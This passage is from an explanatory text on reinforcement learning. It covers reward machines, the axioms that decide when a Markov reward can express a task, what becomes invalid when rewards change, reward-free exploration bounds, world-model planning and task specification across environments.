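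When the designer does know the conditions, a common tool is the reward machine, described in *Reward Machines* (2020). It has a finite number of internal states, each with its own reward function, and events in the environment move it from one state to another. In an office example, when the machine is in one particular internal state, reaching the office ends the run with a reward of 1, and reaching a forbidden square ends it with no reward. A machine with one internal state is an ordinary Markov reward function. Machines with more can express any reward that depends on the history only through a finite set of regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning still work once the internal state is added to the environment's state.

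A reward machine has a finite number of internal states and cannot keep an unlimited count, so it cannot express "visit C exactly as often as A" for runs of any length. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends reward machines to tasks that involve counting. An ordinary reward machine can also output only fixed numbers, such as 1 for bringing gold to the marketplace and 1.1 for bringing platinum. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), which gives this mining example, deals with noisy rewards.

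Adding memory makes the problem larger. For the two-button robot, the number of states doubles from two to four (leaving aside the first step) and the number of policies rises from 4 to 16. If the coffee robot has to remember which of twenty people are waiting, the number of states grows by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, and a learner that uses a table must try every action in each state. Remembering the whole history adds even more states, since a robot with two actions has 2ⁿ possible sequences of n actions. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubted that rewards based on the whole history were a reasonable target for learning, and they kept the states fixed in their analysis.

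### Checking whether a reward function exists

A designer can check whether a task needs memory before adding it. A task that consists of following one deterministic policy doesn't, because a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for every other action makes that policy the best. Only policies that differ from it in states it never reaches can tie with it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call the question of whether a reward function can express such a task "rather trivial". The question is harder when several policies must tie or when the ranking of the other policies matters.

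For these cases, Abel and colleagues use a linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities. This works because a policy's value is linear in the rewards. For example, starting from B with γ = 0.9, the policy "always right" moves right once in B and then at every later step in C. The discount factors for the steps in C sum to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, so the policy's value is r(B, right) + 9 × r(C, right).

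The program treats the rewards as unknowns. It requires the acceptable policies to have equal values and each competing policy to have a value at least ε lower, and it makes ε as large as possible. The rewards have to stay within some range, or multiplying them all by a large number would increase ε without limit. If the largest possible ε is positive, the program returns the rewards. If it is zero, as it is for the two buttons, no suitable reward function exists.

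Checking every competing policy would usually take too long. The program needs to check only the competing policies that differ from an acceptable policy in a single state. Abel and colleagues call these policies the fringe. If a policy further away were the best, a series of one-state improvements would lead to it from an acceptable policy. The first policy in that series outside the acceptable set would belong to the fringe, so the inequalities would already have ruled it out.

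The running time grows polynomially with the size of the environment and the number of acceptable policies, although the list of acceptable policies can be very long. The method also requires that rewards can be any numbers. If every reward must be 0 or 1, deciding whether some reward function matches a set of comparisons between policies is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method is known.

Abel and colleagues ran the program on 200 random sets of acceptable policies in each of many settings to see how common the failures are. The standard environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. Suitable reward functions became rarer as the sets grew larger and especially as the acceptable policies in a set became less alike. They were more common when the acceptable policies only had to beat the others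 and did not have to tie with each other. Failures are therefore not confined to contrived examples, but few people would want a task made of randomly chosen policies, so the experiment does not measure how often a designer would meet one in practice.

In another experiment, the program designed rewards for the grid with the goal and the fire, where 35% of moves now slipped sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent chose a safe direction and relied on slips to make progress. Q-learning soon found one of these policies when it used the designed rewards. With the usual rewards of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour, because those rewards express a different task.

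### Five axioms

Bowling and colleagues looked for a general condition that determines which preferences a Markov reward function can express. They start from preferences among histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and among gambles, which are probability distributions over histories. Each policy produces a gamble over histories of a given length, and one policy is better than another if the designer prefers its gamble at every length from some point onward. Their first four axioms are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

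Completeness requires that, for any two gambles, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them, as when someone is equally happy with an apple or a banana. It rules out pairs that the person cannot compare. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate also prefers an apple to chocolate.

Independence requires that the part two gambles share not affect which one is preferred. Suppose one coin yields an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and an identical coin yields a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas must prefer the first coin, however the coins are weighted. Continuity requires that if someone ranks the banana between the apple and the chocolate, some weighting of the first coin makes tossing it exactly as good as getting a banana for certain.

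A preference that satisfies these four axioms has a utility u for every history, and the designer can use the increase in utility at each step as the reward. The rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so the reward hypothesis holds almost trivially. However, the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it.

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence. Let A be a good dinner, B a poor dinner and t an hour in a queue, and write t·A for the queue followed by the good dinner. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires that

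u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [ u(A) − u(B) ]

for some number γ(t) between 0 and 1 that is the same for all dinners. The queue may be unpleasant, and it may make the choice of dinner matter less, but it must not make the poor dinner the better one. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without utilities, as indifference between two gambles. With γ(t) = 1, the diner tosses a fair coin. In one gamble, heads means queueing for the good dinner and tails means the poor dinner at once. In the other, heads means queueing for the poor dinner and tails means the good one at once. The diner must not care which gamble it is. With γ(t) = 0.9, the coin has to land heads with probability 1/1.9, or about 0.53.

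Their Markov Reward Theorem shows that a preference satisfies all five axioms exactly when there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each step such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

for every later history h, and the designer always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. To derive this formula from the axioms, set the utility of the empty history to 0, define r(t) as the utility of step t alone, and let B in the earlier equation be the empty history. To go the other way, write the formula for A and for B and subtract. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in Lean 4, a system that checks proofs by computer.

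The discount may differ from step to step. A discount of 0 ends the run, and a discount of 1 means no discounting. A fixed discount factor requires the axiom to hold with the same γ for every step. The rewards are unique up to a positive multiplier, but the designer cannot add a constant to them, because the histories being compared can have different lengths.

The axioms also explain why no reward function can express the two-button task. After red, the designer prefers blue to red, so the fifth axiom requires u(blue) to exceed u(red). After blue, the designer prefers red, which requires the opposite. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had earlier excluded this case with a simpler axiom, memorylessness, which requires that the past never change which of two futures is better. Memorylessness is nearly equivalent to temporal γ-indifference,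 but it allows the multiplier γ(t) to be larger than 1. Under either axiom, a designer needs two numbers for each step instead of one for each possible history.

Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that computes the reward function from a preference that satisfies the axioms. It sorts one-step and two-step histories by preference and finds break-even gambles to measure how far apart they are in value. If a step is worth 2 and the same step twice in a row is worth 3.8, its discount is 0.9, because 3.8 = 2 + 0.9 × 2.

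### Several objectives, risk and possibility

The axioms are hard to check for a practical task. Skalse and Abate instead studied three common classes of task. The two researchers require the reward function to reproduce a task's whole ranking of policies, including policies that involve chance, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment.

The first class of tasks has several objectives, each with its own reward function. Skalse and Abate proved that a single reward function can reproduce the desired ranking of policies only if a weighted sum of the separate rewards does. Suppose a robot waters one of two plants each day, and the designer wants the smaller of the two expected totals to be as large as possible. Watering a randomly chosen plant each day is best, and always watering the same plant is worst. But the weighted sum is highest when the robot always waters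 the plant with the larger weight, and if the weights are equal, every policy ties. A single reward function also cannot express strict priorities among objectives or minimum thresholds, except in degenerate cases. Skalse and Abate's result resembles a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, in which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

A reward function with memory cannot reproduce this ranking either, because the ranking violates independence. Always watering the same plant scores 0, whichever plant it is. Tossing a coin once to decide which plant to water every day scores as well as choosing at random each day, because each plant gets half the water on average. But one plant is then certain to get no water. A defender of the axioms could reasonably answer that the designer should care about what happens to the plants in each run, not about the smaller of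 two averages.

The second class involves risk. In an example from Skalse and Abate, a policy that reliably earns 5 may be preferable to one that earns 11 or nothing with equal probability, even though the second averages 5.5. One way to model this caution is to score each run by the square root of its total reward. An agent that has earned nothing so far should then take the certain 5, which scores 2.24, over the gamble, which averages 1.66. An agent that has already earned 100 should gamble, because the gamble now averages 10.27 and the certain 5 scores 10.25. The right choice depends on the total so far, which the state does not include.

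Skalse and Abate proved that no other reward function can build in this caution when the discount factor is at least 0.5. If two reward functions rank all conceivable runs in the same order, the returns under one are a positive multiple of the returns under the other, plus a constant. The new returns therefore cannot be the square root or logarithm of the original returns. An exception is a tree-shaped environment, where only one route leads to each state, so the state identifies the history that led to it.

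In other cases, the designer can add the total reward so far to the state. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls this stock augmentation, and Abel and Ho note that it also allows goals such as keeping the return within a range. Stock augmentation works for the square root because the average of a score over runs satisfies the first four axioms.

A penalty on the variance of the return is harder to express as a reward. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent randomly receives 0 or 1 and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. If the state includes the first reward, a designer can write a reward function that makes this policy the best. But no reward function can reproduce the full ranking of policies, because variance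 is not an average of scores for single runs.

Skalse and Abate call the third class modal tasks, because they concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their main example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". Suppose the robot starts in A and the door between B and C may lock behind it. Entering C should carry a penalty only if the door locks. Skalse and Abate proved that an ordinary reward function can reproduce the task's ranking of policies in any one environment, but no single reward function can do so in every environment unless the task does not really depend on the transitions. Abel and colleagues found that even an ordinary set of acceptable policies can need different rewards in different environments. To write the reward function, a designer would have to use the transitions to work out every state from which the robot can return, but reinforcement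 learning is supposed to work when nobody knows the transitions.

Researchers have built special algorithms for some tasks in each of the three classes. Skalse and Abate suggest a more general method for tasks with several objectives. If the overall score is a smooth function of the values of the separate objectives, an agent can improve its policy by following the gradient of that score.

### Should goals satisfy the axioms?

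*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* argues that anyone who writes a Markov reward function forces the goal to satisfy all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate. The paper's other two "dogmas" are the field's habit of modelling environments rather than agents, and its treatment of learning as a search for a solution after which learning can stop. The paper proposes abandoning both but keeping the reward hypothesis, with more attention to its limits. It concedes that the hypothesis is not really a dogma, since Sutton proposed it to organize thinking about goals and it led to many of the field's best results.

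One of its objections is to completeness. Happiness and justice may have no common measure, and the same may be true of a walk on the beach and a breakfast, but a reward function gives each a number anyway. A defender of completeness can reply that an agent has to act, and that its choices will favour one or the other whatever its designer thinks. However, an agent can choose between two things without holding either that one is better or that they are exactly equal.

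The other objection, to independence, rests on a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In a common version, people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many prefer the chance of $5 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both, so switching violates independence.

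Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend independence by imagining a coin that someone has tossed but not yet revealed. If it landed on the side where both gambles give the same prize, the choice makes no difference. If it landed on the other side, the person should choose the prize they prefer. Either way, the shared prize gives no reason to switch. Bowling and colleagues add that people's irrational behaviour does not refute the theorem, because someone's goal is separate from how well they pursue it. Mathematics cannot settle whether Allais's choices are mistakes or reflect a real concern for certainty.

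Limits on an average are a more practical example. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as possible while scratching the walls at most once a day on average. Under plan A, it makes one delivery and one scratch a day. Under plan B, it makes five deliveries and two scratches, and under plan C it stays at home. A is better than B because B breaks the limit. But if a fair coin decides each day between the chosen plan and C, B averages 2.5 deliveries and one scratch, which is within the limit and better than A's 0.5 deliveries. Mixing both plans with the same alternative has reversed the preference, which violates independence. The best policy for this task has to be random, whereas an MDP with a single reward function always has a deterministic best policy.

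Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that animals have goals of this kind. Quantities such as body temperature have lethal limits, so an animal has to keep them within bounds rather than maximize anything, and it may have to gather food while keeping risk below a limit. They concede that a single reward can represent several drives, since a fixed formula can combine them and the state can include whatever changes their weights. They also argue that completeness fails because nothing ranks grass against grasshoppers, but this is a weaker objection to the reward hypothesis because it concerns the products of evolution rather than one agent's choice between outcomes. They say they are not contesting the hypothesis on its own terms.

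One can also give up only continuity. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it outweighs every difference among safe outcomes. Representing this preference requires two numbers instead of one. An unsafe event ends the run with a reward of (−1, 0), and a safe one earns (0, r). The agent first minimizes the probability of disaster and uses the second number only to break ties. In their example, a robot gives up a high reward to take a safer route, but when it starts from a place where both routes are equally dangerous, it goes for the high reward.

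Because independence still holds, much of the usual theory still applies. Shakerinava and colleagues proved that some deterministic policy is best from every starting state, provided that each of the numbers is discounted. Their basic construction does not discount the probability of disaster, so the guarantee does not directly cover that construction. They also accept that a single reward may be enough when the designer knows the environment and it does not change. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so a large enough penalty for disaster will usually make the same policy best, but the designer has to know the environment to tell how large the penalty must be. A strict priority can also be unreasonable, since the robot would give up all its deliveries to reduce the risk of disaster by one in a billion. Shakerinava and colleagues recommend it only where no trade-off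 is acceptable, which they say may be uncommon in practice.

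## What stops being valid when the reward changes

Suppose the robot has learned its first task, with the reward in C, and the designer then moves the reward to A. By then the robot may hold a table of Q values, a policy, a model of the transitions and a log of its steps. The model is still correct because the walls haven't moved. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) notes in its definitions that a reward function has no effect on how the process evolves. The log is also still valid, except for its rewards, which the robot can replace if it has the new reward function.

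The values and the policy do not survive, because both combine the transitions with the old reward. "Always right" used to be worth 8.1, 9 and 10 from A, B and C. It is now worth 1, 0 and 0, since a robot that starts in A collects a single reward as it leaves and a robot that starts elsewhere collects nothing. The best policy is now "always left", worth 10, 9 and 8.1. Every entry in the table of optimal Q values changes:

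| Room and action | Reward in C | Reward in A |
|---|---|---|
| A, left | 7.29 | 10 |
| A, right | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| B, left | 7.29 | 9 |
| B, right | 9 | 7.29 |
| C, left | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| C, right | 10 | 7.29 |

The robot cannot repair the old table by subtracting the old reward and adding the new one. The value of 9 for going right from B depends on how soon and how often the robot will be in C and on the reward there, but the table stores only the result. An agent that stores how often it will visit each room under its policy keeps that information separate from the rewards. Some changes, such as multiplying every reward by 7, make the old values wrong but leave the policy valid.

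### Relearning and replanning

A robot that has only the Q table must learn the second task from experience, starting with values that are wrong for that task. If it starts in C with the finished table from the first task, a learning rate of 0.5 and no exploration, it bumps into the wall and moves back and forth between B and C, lowering one value a little with each unrewarded step. It tries going left from B only when the value of going right has fallen below 7.29, so it first enters A after 20 steps. In A, going right still has the higher value, so the robot leaves again. It takes 32 steps to end up in A for good.

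A robot with a transition model can put the new reward into the optimality equation and run value iteration. Two sweeps give the policy "always left" before the robot has moved, and it then walks from C to A in two steps. A robot with a log but no model can do nearly as well by replacing the logged rewards with the new ones and replaying the logged steps through Q-learning over and over, as Watkins and Dayan suggested.

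Replanning requires less new experience but more memory and computation. A full transition model stores a probability for every combination of state, action and next state, whereas a Q table stores one number for every state and action. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, contrasts agents that use their model only during training with online planners. Agents in the Dreamer family train a policy and a value function on runs that the model generates. Both become outdated when the reward changes, although the agent can retrain them without new experience. An online planner searches for an action each time it has to choose one, using an explicitly stated objective, so a designer can change the objective without retraining anything.

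Changing the reward does not invalidate a model of the transitions, but the model may still be inadequate for the new task. A robot that has practised the first task has mostly moved right. Suppose it has never gone left from B, and its model assumes that an untried action leaves it where it is. This error is harmless in the first task, because going left from B has a value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 in the model, less than the 9 for going right. In the second task, the same error makes A seem unreachable from B and C, so every policy looks worthless from those states. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) warn in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that data collected for one task may neglect regions that matter only for others.

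### Habits and goals in animals

Psychologists use changes in reward to distinguish habits from goal-directed behaviour. Abel and Ho give the example of a rat that has learned to find water in a maze. Experimenters move the water, and if the rat soon stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that it was pursuing a goal.

In a well-known experiment from the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food. They then removed the lever and made the food unattractive by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea. Finally, they returned the lever but delivered no food, so the rats could not learn by pressing that the result had become unpleasant. They could only infer this by combining what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. Rats with moderate training pressed less, as a replanning agent would. Adams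 found that rats with much longer training kept pressing, as an agent with stored Q values would, although later studies have not always reproduced this effect.

### The price of being ready for every reward

If the designer expects the reward to change, the agent can explore with that in mind. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much data this takes. They count episodes, which are runs of a fixed length, and use four symbols:

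- S is the number of states.
- A is the number of actions (not the room).
- H is the number of steps in an episode.
- ε is the permitted shortfall, so the agent's policy must have an expected total reward within ε of the best possible.

Each step has a reward between 0 and 1, there is no discounting, and the episode counts here leave out constants and logarithmic factors. In the hardest environments of a given size, an agent that knows its reward function from the start needs about SAH²/ε² episodes, while an agent that must be ready for every reward function needs at least S²AH²/ε², which is S times as many. For the monster game, which has 250 states, that means 250 times as much data.

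The extra factor arises because the robot has to learn more about each action. Suppose a lobby has several buttons, each of which sends the robot to one of 100 rooms with nearly equal probabilities. If the robot knows that 50 particular rooms give a reward of 1 and the others give 0, it only needs each button's chance of leading to a rewarded room, which it can estimate to within ε in about 1/ε² presses. If any set of rooms might be rewarded later, the robot needs all 100 probabilities, and estimating them together to the same accuracy takes about 100/ε² presses. Jin and colleagues' proof uses many such lobbies at the ends of a branching corridor. A later reward could force the robot to go to any one of them, so it has to learn the buttons in all of them.

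Their algorithm has two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent receives no real reward. For each state s and step h, the algorithm sets an artificial reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise, then runs an existing learning method with that reward. This produces a collection of policies for reaching every state at every step. Each policy picks an action at random when the agent reaches the target state, so that the agent tries them all. The algorithm then repeatedly draws a policy from the collection, runs it for an episode and records the steps.

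In the planning phase, the algorithm estimates the transition probabilities by counting how often each action led to each next state. Given a reward function, a standard planner such as value iteration then finds a policy for it. The same log can be used with any number of reward functions.

Some states are so hard to reach that the agent will never visit them often enough to have good counts. It can safely ignore a state if no policy reaches it with probability above ε/(2SH²) at any step. A visit to such a state can affect the total reward by at most H, and there are at most SH state-step pairs, so ignoring all such states lowers the expected total reward by at most ε/2.

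With enough episodes, the estimated model gives every policy a value within ε of its true value, whatever the reward function. If the planner then finds a policy within ε of the best one in the model, that policy is within 3ε of the best one in reality. The model may underestimate the value of the truly best policy by up to ε, the planner's policy may fall short of the model's best by up to ε, and the model may overestimate the value of the planner's policy by up to ε.

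The original algorithm needed about H³ times as many episodes as the lower bound, and later work removed the excess. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) replaced the many separate learning runs with a single rule. The agent keeps an upper bound on how wrong its model could be about the value of each action under any reward, moves toward where that bound is largest, and stops when the bound at the starting state is below ε/2. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and Ji, 2020) matched the lower bound up to logarithmic factors for environments whose transition probabilities stay the same throughout an episode. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proved that the lower bound rises to S²AH³/ε² if the probabilities can differ from step to step, so no exploration method can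 remove the factor of S in general. An existing algorithm already achieves this bound.

### When the preparation pays

Often a designer needs only N reward functions, fixed before the agent explores, even if the agent learns them afterwards. Zhang, Ma and Singla showed that the number of episodes needed then grows with log N. Going from ten tasks to a thousand triples log N, whereas it would multiply the number of episodes by a hundred if the agent learned each task separately. In their setting, the agent receives only sampled rewards for its logged steps, not the reward functions themselves, and they proved that this makes the growth with log N unavoidable.

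They also found that for a single task, an agent that ignored the reward while exploring needed about as many episodes as the corresponding algorithm that used it. Pursuing reward while exploring may do little to speed up learning, though it matters if the agent has to perform well during training.

Li and colleagues gave a stronger result for small ε. If the number of fixed rewards is at most polynomial in S, A and H, about SAH³/ε² episodes suffice for all of them. A single known reward requires about the same number when transitions can vary by step. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm achieves the same rate over a wider range of ε.

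The condition that the rewards are fixed in advance is easy to overlook. After a thousand presses of one button in the lobby, some rooms will by chance appear too often in the log. A list of rewards written beforehand is unlikely to favour exactly those rooms, but a designer who writes the reward after studying the log might. Designers often work in a similar way. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zhou and Gu, 2021) describes engineers who change the reward, retrain the agent, check its behaviour and repeat. Jin and colleagues' guarantee covers rewards chosen in response to earlier results, and even rewards chosen by an adversary who has seen the data.

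The bounds suggest that preparing for every reward takes about as much data as learning S tasks separately, so in the monster game it would start to save data after about 250 tasks. A designer who could list those tasks beforehand would need even less data by preparing only for them. Li and colleagues call preparing for all rewards overly conservative when only a few matter. The case for preparing for every reward is strongest when data are expensive and nobody knows what the later questions will be. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two examples, a regulator who must judge a deployed system by several safety criteria after the data are in, and researchers who reanalyse a drug trial for outcomes that its design did not specify.

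All these bounds grow with the number of states, so they are useless for a game with as many states as backgammon. An agent for such a game needs features, which are numbers that describe states and actions and let it generalize from one to another. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) showed that whether preparation is feasible then depends on the choice of features. If both the transition probabilities and the rewards are linear in d features, about d³H⁶/ε² episodes suffice, however many states there are.

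If only the optimal Q function is linear in the features, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially, even in a deterministic environment. Learning a good policy for one known reward in such an environment takes only a polynomial number. Features that are good enough for finding the best policy for one task may therefore be inadequate for the next, because they need not contain enough information about the transitions. The exponential growth disappears if the agent has a simulator that it can start in any state.

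### Learned models that plan for new goals

Robots that work from camera images have no list of states to count, so researchers instead train neural networks, called world models, to predict what will follow from an action. Many predict a compressed description of the next image, called its encoding, rather than the image itself. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) describes the usual problem, in which an agent must solve a variety of tasks using a fixed collection of recorded states and actions with no rewards.

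*V-JEPA 2* (2025) trains a world model for a robot arm on about 62 hours of video, with no information about rewards, tasks or success. To set a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner samples many action sequences and uses the model to predict where each would lead. It keeps the sequences whose predicted encodings are closest to that of the picture, samples new ones around them, and repeats. The robot carries out the first action, then plans again. The distance to the encoded picture serves as a negative reward, so changing the task only requires a different picture. In two laboratories not shown in the training videos, the arm moved its gripper to within 4 centimetres of the target. To pick up an object and put it elsewhere, it needed two intermediate pictures as well as the final one.

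Given only the final picture, this planner failed every pick-and-place trial in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026). The arm must first move away from the final position to fetch the object, and a planner that looks a short way ahead scores this as moving away from the goal. Looking further ahead is difficult because the model's errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. The paper adds a second model that predicts over longer intervals and supplies intermediate goals for the original short-range planner to reach. With this second model, the arm succeeded in 70% of trials with a cup and 60% with a box.

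The same paper measured how success declines with distance in a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place. With the goal 25 steps away, the single-level planner succeeded 84% of the time and the two-level planner 89%. At 75 steps, they succeeded 17% and 61% of the time. The best of three methods that act from previously learned policies, without planning with a model, fell from 55% to 20%. Keeping the model and planning afresh therefore worked better here than trying to learn in advance how to reach every goal, although the single-level planner lost its advantage at 75 steps.

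A planner can also take its goal in words. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) predicts outcomes in a space that also represents text, so the planner can compare each one with a written description of the task. The planner solved 87% of 288 simulated tasks with new instructions and new visual details. Ten fine-tuned models that map images and instructions directly to actions averaged 22%.

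### Errors that planning inherits

A planner searches for actions that look good in the model, and an action can look good because the model is wrong. *SAFER* describes how this draws planners towards errors in regions the training data did not cover. Suppose the robot's model is right about five of the six moves but predicts that going right from C leads straight to A. With the reward in A, that move seems to be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 8.1 for going left, so the robot in C pushes against the wall forever unless it updates the model after bumping into it. *SAFER* uses a similar remedy, refitting its model to the states the planner reaches.

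*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. The paper proves that when the set of policies is large, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all equal. Low prediction error does not guarantee the right order. The paper also proves that if a model reverses a pair of policies, a wrong reward function combined with the correct transitions could have reversed the same pair. If the designer tolerates small reversals, there is a planning horizon within which larger ones cannot occur.

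Which errors matter depends on the task. In *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), researchers added noise to the model variable that indicated which goal was active. The agent succeeded in 197 of 240 runs, walked into a hazard in 35 and ran out of time in 8. The outcome depended on whether the noise changed the apparent goal when the agent had to choose a direction, and the model's total prediction error did not show whether this had happened. A model that has been checked on one task therefore may not be good enough for another, even in the same environment.

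Some plans fail because of the search, however, rather than the model. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, tested three world models on pushing the T-shaped block and on two navigation tasks. The models' standard planners failed in 135 of 1,188 runs. A different planner failed in only 61, using the same models, the same measure of distance to the goal and the same number of simulated plans. The search therefore caused at least 55% of the original failures (the lower 95% confidence bound was 38%).

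Two of the models read actions in blocks of five, but the standard planner chose the five actions independently, so they tended to cancel out. The new planner improved results by choosing one action and holding it for the whole block. With one of the models, DINO-WM, success rose from 92% to 94.7% on the pushing task and to 98.7% and 100% on the navigation tasks. Of the 61 failures that remained across all three models, 43 were on the pushing task, and better planners may avoid some of those.

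## Why the same task can need a different reward in a different environment

Moving the reward from C to A gives the robot a new task in the same rooms. A reward function can also stop producing the right behaviour when the task stays the same but the environment changes. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) compares a reward function to a program whose input is an environment and whose output is a policy. A programmer wants one program to handle every input, but designers often have to adjust their rewards and retrain the agent for each new environment.

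### A penalty that fails on a slippery floor

Suppose a robot should reach a goal without touching anything on the way. It can squeeze past a table, but it always bumps the table once before reaching the goal. It can also take a detour, where it slips with probability p and stays stuck against a wall forever, and otherwise reaches the goal without contact. Only the detour can accomplish the task, and it does so with probability 1 − p, so it is the right choice for every p below 1.

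Littman and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.8, the reward for reaching the goal to 1 and the penalty for each step in contact to r. Both routes reach the goal on the second step, so the goal is worth 0.8² = 0.64 at the start. One bump on the first step costs 0.8r. A stuck robot pays at every step from the first, which costs (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …)r = 4r. The values of the two actions are therefore:

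squeeze: 0.64 − 0.8r

detour: 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr

The detour has the higher value when

r(0.8 − 4p) > 0.64p

At p = 0.1, any r above 0.16 works. If the floor becomes slightly more slippery and p rises to 0.12, r has to exceed 0.24, so a designer who had settled on 0.2 must rewrite the reward. From p = 0.2 upwards, the left side is zero or negative for every penalty, so no penalty works. A larger r only makes matters worse, because the detour now leads to at least as much expected contact as the bump. The task depends on whether the robot touches anything at all, while the return depends on how much contact there is and how soon. (At p = 0.3, an r below −0.48 would make the detour best, but that means paying the robot to bump into things.)

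Littman and colleagues conclude that no reward function creates the right incentives at p = 0.3. This holds only if every kind of contact carries the same penalty. A penalty of 1 for the table and none for the wall would make the detour best for every p below 1, since a stuck robot already loses the goal reward. But the designer would have to know that the wall traps the robot. In a building where the robot could scrape along the wall and carry on, the same rewards would not penalize it for scraping.

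A better repair is to add one fact to the state, namely whether the robot has already touched something. The designer can then charge for the first contact only, and the detour is best when r > 0.8p/(1 − p). The table compares the two penalties:

| Slip probability p | Penalty per step must exceed | One-off penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.19 | 3.04 | 0.19 |
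| 0.3 | no penalty works | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | no penalty works | 7.2 |

For every p below 1, a large enough one-off penalty now makes the detour the better choice, but the size required still depends on p. The designer can remove this dependence by dropping the penalty and giving the goal reward only if the robot has touched nothing. Squeezing past is then worth 0 and the detour is worth 0.64(1 − p), so the detour is better for every p below 1.

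Discounting can still favor a shorter route over a more reliable one. A two-step route that succeeds with probability 0.9 is worth 0.9 × 0.8², or 0.576, while a four-step route that always succeeds is worth 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Without discounting, a policy's value would equal its probability of success, but the task would be harder to learn.

### Two environments with no common reward

Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without having one that suits them all. In their proof, a robot starts in a lobby that sends it to room X or room Y with equal probability. It should press red whenever it is in X and blue whenever it is in Y. In one building, red keeps the robot in its room and blue moves it to the other, so a robot that follows the instruction ends up staying in X. A reward of 1 in X and −1 in Y makes following the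 instruction the best behavior. In a second building, the buttons have the opposite effects, so following the instruction leaves the robot in Y and the rewards must be reversed.

The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the room. If it can also depend on the action, a reward of 1 for pressing the correct button works in both buildings. Abel and colleagues suspected that some tasks need different rewards in different environments even when rewards can depend on actions, and a task defined by a ranking of policies is an example. Suppose the lobby sends the robot to X with probability q and otherwise to Y, and the run ends after one press. The designer ranks pressing red in both rooms first, pressing blue in both rooms last, and the two policies that press red in only one room equal. Let x and y be the extra reward for pressing red instead of blue in X and in Y. The tie requires qx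 = (1 − q)y. In a building with q = 1/2, x must equal y, and in one with q = 1/4, x must be three times y. Only x = y = 0 meets both conditions, but then all four policies tie, so no single reward produces the designer's ranking in both buildings.

A designer who can list the possible environments can check whether a single reward function works in all of them. Abel and colleagues combine the constraints from every environment in one linear program, which finds such a function whenever one exists. The designer still has to know each environment's transitions.

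### Describing the task in temporal logic

Another approach is to state the task in a language that does not mention probabilities or amounts of reward. One such language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used to specify how programs should behave. It combines statements such as "the robot is at the goal" with "and", "or", "not" and operators for time, including "always", "eventually" and "until". *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives several standard control problems as examples. Balancing a pole on a cart is "always upright", and swinging up a pendulum and holding it there is "eventually always upright". The slippery-floor task is "no contact until the goal".

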